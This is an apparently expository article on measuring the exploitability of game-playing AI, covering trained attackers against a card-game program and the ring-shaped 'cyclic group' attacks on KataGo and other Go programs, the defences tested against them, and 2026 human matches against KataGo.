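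In Goofspiel with 15 cards, LAMIR beat Regularized Nash Dynamics in 80% of games. The game is too large to compute an exact best response, so LAMIR's exploitability is unknown, and a high win rate against one opponent does not measure it.

Max Rudolph and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for several larger games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces. Over thousands of training runs, deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation did no better than generic policy-gradient methods. The convergence proofs for those three approaches evidently give little practical advantage once a network replaces the table.

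### What a trained attacker can miss

When finding an exact best response would take too much computation, researchers train an opponent to exploit the player instead. The opponent's average winnings, which Timbers and colleagues call approximate exploitability, are only a lower bound on the true exploitability. For example, suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker that has learned only to play rock averages 0 against this player, so the measured exploitability is 0, although the true value is 1/4. A low measurement can mean either that the player is hard to exploit or that the attacker has not learned enough.

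Rubin (2026) used this method in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* on programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. At the start of a battle, an opponent may hold any of roughly 2^101 combinations of cards, far too many to list. The champion program, ByteRL, plays from a network without search. Rubin's program samples possible opposing hands and decks, tests plans for its whole turn against each sample, and chooses the plan with the best average.

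Both sides had the same deck and took turns going first, so a perfect player would win at least half its games against anyone. An attacker win rate above 50% is therefore evidence that the program is exploitable. Rubin trained attackers for 250 rounds against frozen copies of each program, using 32 decks. The table gives the average of the last five tests.

| Victim | Attacker's win rate | Exploitability, in percentage points of win rate |
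|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | at least 40.1 |
| Rubin's program, 16 samples | 61.9% | at least 11.9 |
| Rubin's program, 64 samples | 69.3% | at least 19.3 |

Rubin describes a program as closely matched with ByteRL and 28 points harder for a trained attacker to exploit. These two results came from different versions of the program. The version that won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL used 64 samples and did not know its opponent's deck. The version that held the attacker to 61.9% used 16 samples and did know the deck. Rubin's figures therefore do not establish that any single version achieved both results.

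The gap may also be partly due to the attack. Rubin's program draws new samples before each turn, so it may play less predictably than ByteRL, and an attacker might need longer to learn how to beat it. Using 64 samples instead of 16 made the program easier to beat, which suggests that the numbers don't measure only the quality of its play. A stronger attacker could raise either figure, perhaps by different amounts. Rubin did not attack the version that beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games under the official time limit, so its exploitability remains unmeasured.

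## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and their defences

In full-size Go, the evidence on exploitability comes from attackers trained to beat a particular program. Their win rates give only a lower bound on how exploitable that program is. Against KataGo, an attacker that amateurs can beat wins nearly every game, so the bound is close to the maximum. The defences that researchers have tested made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it safe.

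### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their attacker uses the same kind of network and tree search as KataGo, but it trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, because its own network would predict the attacker's moves, which are very different from KataGo's.

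An attacker starting from random weights would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so training began against an early version that used no search. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger opponent, first later versions of KataGo and then KataGo with more search visits per move. The attacker's network has about 1 million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

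The first attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker takes one corner and leaves a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes as if the game were settled, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules that KataGo trained on, the stray stones stop it from scoring that area. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against passing too early completely stopped the attack, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

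Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It uses a different method, which also works against the original KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. Its win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600 visits throughout.

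These results are strong evidence for the forcing claim. Nobody knows which colour wins 19 × 19 Go with perfect play, but they cannot both lose. If KataGo played half of the 1,000 games with each colour, the attacker won at least 94.6% of the games against each colour. In that case, KataGo must have done far worse with at least one colour than perfect play guarantees.

### Rings of stones

An empty point next to a stone is called a liberty. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces.

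A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a closed ring. The attacker places a small group of its own stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it. The attacker then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way out. Tseng and colleagues expect an amateur to find this defence virtually every time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

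People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, at 100,000 visits.

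The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often got the other programs' moves wrong. KataGo's author, David Wu, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings and found that all three badly misjudged them. Several programs therefore share this weakness, even though an attacker trained on one may not be able to exploit the others.

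### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu thinks the cause is the way KataGo's network counts liberties. The network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours, and information about a distant stone travels one step per layer. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total along the group in one direction and adding each stone's liberties on the way.

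In a row of five stones with one liberty each, the middle stone would receive a count of two from the left and two from the right, add its own and get the correct total of five. The method also works for groups that branch, as long as no branch leads back to its starting point. In a ring, however, the counts come round again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has four liberties left, each next to a different stone. After 20 layers, the counts from both directions have gone all the way round, so a stone with no liberty of its own would get a total of eight. After 40 layers, the total would be 16, and a ring in serious danger would look safe.

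Wu tested this explanation by editing misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. The error disappeared, which supports his explanation. Wang and colleagues found consistent evidence inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The network's internal signals were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Neither result shows that the network counts liberties in exactly the way Wu describes.

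A correct method would have to keep track of which stones each count had already passed. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. Because large rings are rare, the simpler rule works in more than 99.9% of games, so training does little to replace it. Small rings, such as the one around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can recognise them.

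Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation, a convolutional network combined with scarce data. He also had evidence from a change in KataGo's training, in which a few tenths of a percent of self-play games now started from positions that already contained rings. Within two months, the network's move choices and estimates had shifted dramatically in many such positions, and they were still improving.

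### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: starting some training games from positions with rings, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. They then trained new attackers against each finished network. The table also includes two earlier results from Wang and colleagues. Most attackers started from an earlier attacker, so the table gives both each attacker's total compute, as a share of the victim's, and the new training it needed. A GPU-day is a day of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

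| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Total attack compute, as a share of the victim's | New training, in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 2,223 |
| KataGo, May 2023, seeded | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo, December 2023, seeded | Ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% | 1,098 |
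| KataGo, May 2024, seeded | Large ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% | 293 |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% | 1,005 |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% | about 1,240 |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, second separate attacker | 512 / 4,096 | 91% / 5% | 9% | 211 |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 409 |

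### Seeding the training games

The KataGo project introduced the first defence in December 2022, at first seeding 0.08% of self-play games with positions from the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. After more training against the seeded networks, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and still won 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

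Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network after a year of this training. One of their attackers still won with rings. The other started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, and it learned what the researchers call the gift attack.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But that capture would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The attacker then rescues a group that would otherwise have been captured. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule currently forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

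In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds larger, elongated rings. It won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Its training started from the 2023 ring attacker and took another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the network it beat.

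Pelrine reproduced some of these attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the December 2023 ring attack at 512 visits, but three to beat the same network with the larger ring at 4,096 visits. His gift attack worked at one visit, but not at 256 or 512.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the original KataGo network further, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved network and repeated the cycle nine times.

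The defence worked well against attacks that the network had already seen. In every round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. But the ninth attacker, which the network had not trained against, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

In the experiment, each new network could still beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 visits, so it was not simply forgetting its earlier defences. Its training data still included the games from every previous round, which probably helped. In the online discussion with Wu, one commenter had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then unlearn this while learning to avoid them in another.

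The new attackers won with new kinds of ring. The second attacker built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth let KataGo enter their own territory and cut off a small group at its edge. The ninth used a compact diamond of stones. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who can beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but what the network learned about one attack did not transfer reliably to the next.

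To test the final network against attacks from outside this sequence, the researchers trained two more attackers that had never played the intermediate networks. Both rediscovered ring attacks. One leaves many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them on the next move. In the researchers' example, KataGo connects two parts of its ring instead of making any of these captures, and immediately loses the whole ring.

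Both attackers won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. The final network was therefore better protected at high visits than the original KataGo, though the ninth attacker shows it was not safe there. The two attackers' success at 512 visits did not come mainly from searching more than the victim, because each still won at least 13% of its games without searching at all.

The defence also made the program somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final network, although both are far stronger than any person.

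### A network with a different design

The third defence tested whether convolution caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. It played at about the level of top professionals when it used tens of thousands of visits, and won two of three games against professionals. Without any extra training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. A further 409 GPU-days of training raised the attacker's win rate to 78% at 65,536 visits. That was a lot of compute relative to the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer. But the transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks. On an 11 × 11 board, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that was won for Black. When the researchers changed one stone to break White's ring,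 the estimate fell to 1.7%. Convolution is evidently not necessary for the flaw, though a transformer with many more than this one's 16 layers might do better.

### What attack and defence cost

Excluding the transformer, the new attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained took between 5% and 26% as much computing as their victims. The 26% is for the ninth attacker and includes the training of all the attackers before it, since each started from the last. The victim's total likewise includes the attackers it trained against, and counting only the victim's own training raises the figure to 33%. For someone who already has the eighth attacker, though, training the ninth takes only about 5% as much computing as the victim's own training.

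Training the network to defend against a known attack took much less compute than training the attacker. The nine rounds used 282 GPU-days to train the defending network and 5,114 to train the attackers, about 18 times as much. The ratio is still about 15 without the ninth attacker, which served only to test the defence. In the fourth round, the network trained for 8 GPU-days and the attacker for 1,195.

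Most of the effort in this kind of defence therefore goes into finding attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, and that faster methods of finding them would make this approach more practical. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be. If the network kept learning each kind of ring separately, the defender might have to find a very large number of attacks.

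The new training needed for each ring attack on KataGo fell from 2,223 GPU-days to 1,155, 1,098 and then 293, partly because each new attacker could build on an older one. But the attacks became less effective against deep search. The original attacker won 72% of its games at ten million visits, while the attackers of the seeded networks won between 27% and 56% at 65,536 visits.

These trends are hard to extrapolate. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. One of the separate attackers in the nine-round experiment stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, and more training might have produced a similar jump or no improvement. In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Their results therefore support the cost claim for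 the networks they tested but leave the persistence claim open.

### Which argument fits the attacks

Lack of capacity alone is a poor explanation for the ring attacks, mainly because networks of the same size learned to handle particular kinds of ring after training on them. Amateurs also learn the idea easily, which shows that it is simple, but a network might still need a lot of capacity to represent it. Capacity may still matter in the way Wu suggests, if training favours a rule that needs little capacity and almost always works over one that needs more but always works.

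The transformer experiment gives no sign that enlarging the network would soon solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues enlarged it in two steps during training, from 8 million to 29 million weights. Each switch to a larger network briefly lowered vulnerability, because the new network started from random weights, but the vulnerability soon returned. Overall, the stronger versions were more vulnerable to the original attacker. These networks are small by current standards, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger ones.

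The coverage argument fits the original weakness well. Large rings were rare in KataGo's training, several other programs trained by self-play misjudged them too, and the network's judgements changed after the project added more games with large rings. KataGo's ordinary training continued at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the changes were concentrated in the positions the new games were meant to teach.

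A shortage of rings in the training games cannot explain the later failures. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the network's training games were against attackers that specialised in rings, at least 180 times Wu's estimate of the natural rate. The network still lost to another variant. This training should have been more than enough if the network had treated all large rings alike. It did not, so each variant needed its own examples, and the training included only a few variants.

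The main problem by then was poor generalisation, and its cause is still uncertain. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, but all the vulnerable programs they discuss probably train roughly as AlphaZero does, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general. They suggest trying methods that train against a population of opponents, and defences that keep updating the network during an attack.

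These attacks give little support to the geometric argument. The theorems concern mistakes close to almost every position, whereas the attacker spends much of the game preparing the position and keeps returning to the same recognisable pattern. The attacks do resemble adversarial examples in that a single stone can decide whether the network misjudges a ring.

The attackers won with their characteristic methods only on boards of at least 11 × 11, and one of them needed 15 × 15. They were trained mostly on the full-size board, so KataGo may have weaknesses on smaller boards that this training didn't find. But KataGo may also play almost perfectly on very small boards. Its developer considers 8 × 8 Go tentatively solved, though without a proof.

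### Ke Jie's advice and Shin Jin-seo's match

Ring attacks have also entered public discussion of Go. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people could now beat the strongest programs by playing dumb. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described messy moves that the program follows passively until it is worn down, which he said works even when the program has a nine-stone head start. He said the method came from research that pitted weak programs against strong ones.

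His account closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues, including Pelrine's nine-stone win, so it probably describes the same weakness. Messy play alone is unlikely to be enough, because Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written strategies and none worked well against KataGo once they had fixed its passing. Ke Jie also said that he would have won his 2017 match against DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he lost 3–0, if he had known the trick. Similar flaws in later programs make this plausible, but nobody has tested the trick on AlphaGo.

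A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in each game. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus overtime. He still lost the first game after a small mistake at move 90 that KataGo punished immediately, as described in 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

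According to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026), Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He opened with the Flying Dagger, a long corner sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost a game to a professional who used it. But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin chose the sequence because it fills a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

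He won the third game by 11.5 points with a similar plan of avoiding fights and securing territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) notes that the match was not on equal terms and estimates that he started that game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. By that estimate, he lost about 14 points of his lead in the second game and 7 in the third. KataGo outplayed him in both games but could not make up the whole handicap.

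Shin's wins are impressive, since professionals had done very badly against KataGo with the same handicap, but they are not evidence that he found an exploit. With two extra stones for Black, White almost certainly loses against perfect play, so KataGo probably did no worse than the value of the game. Pelrine's win is evidence of an exploit, because he gave KataGo nine stones, so it almost certainly started from a winning position and still lost.
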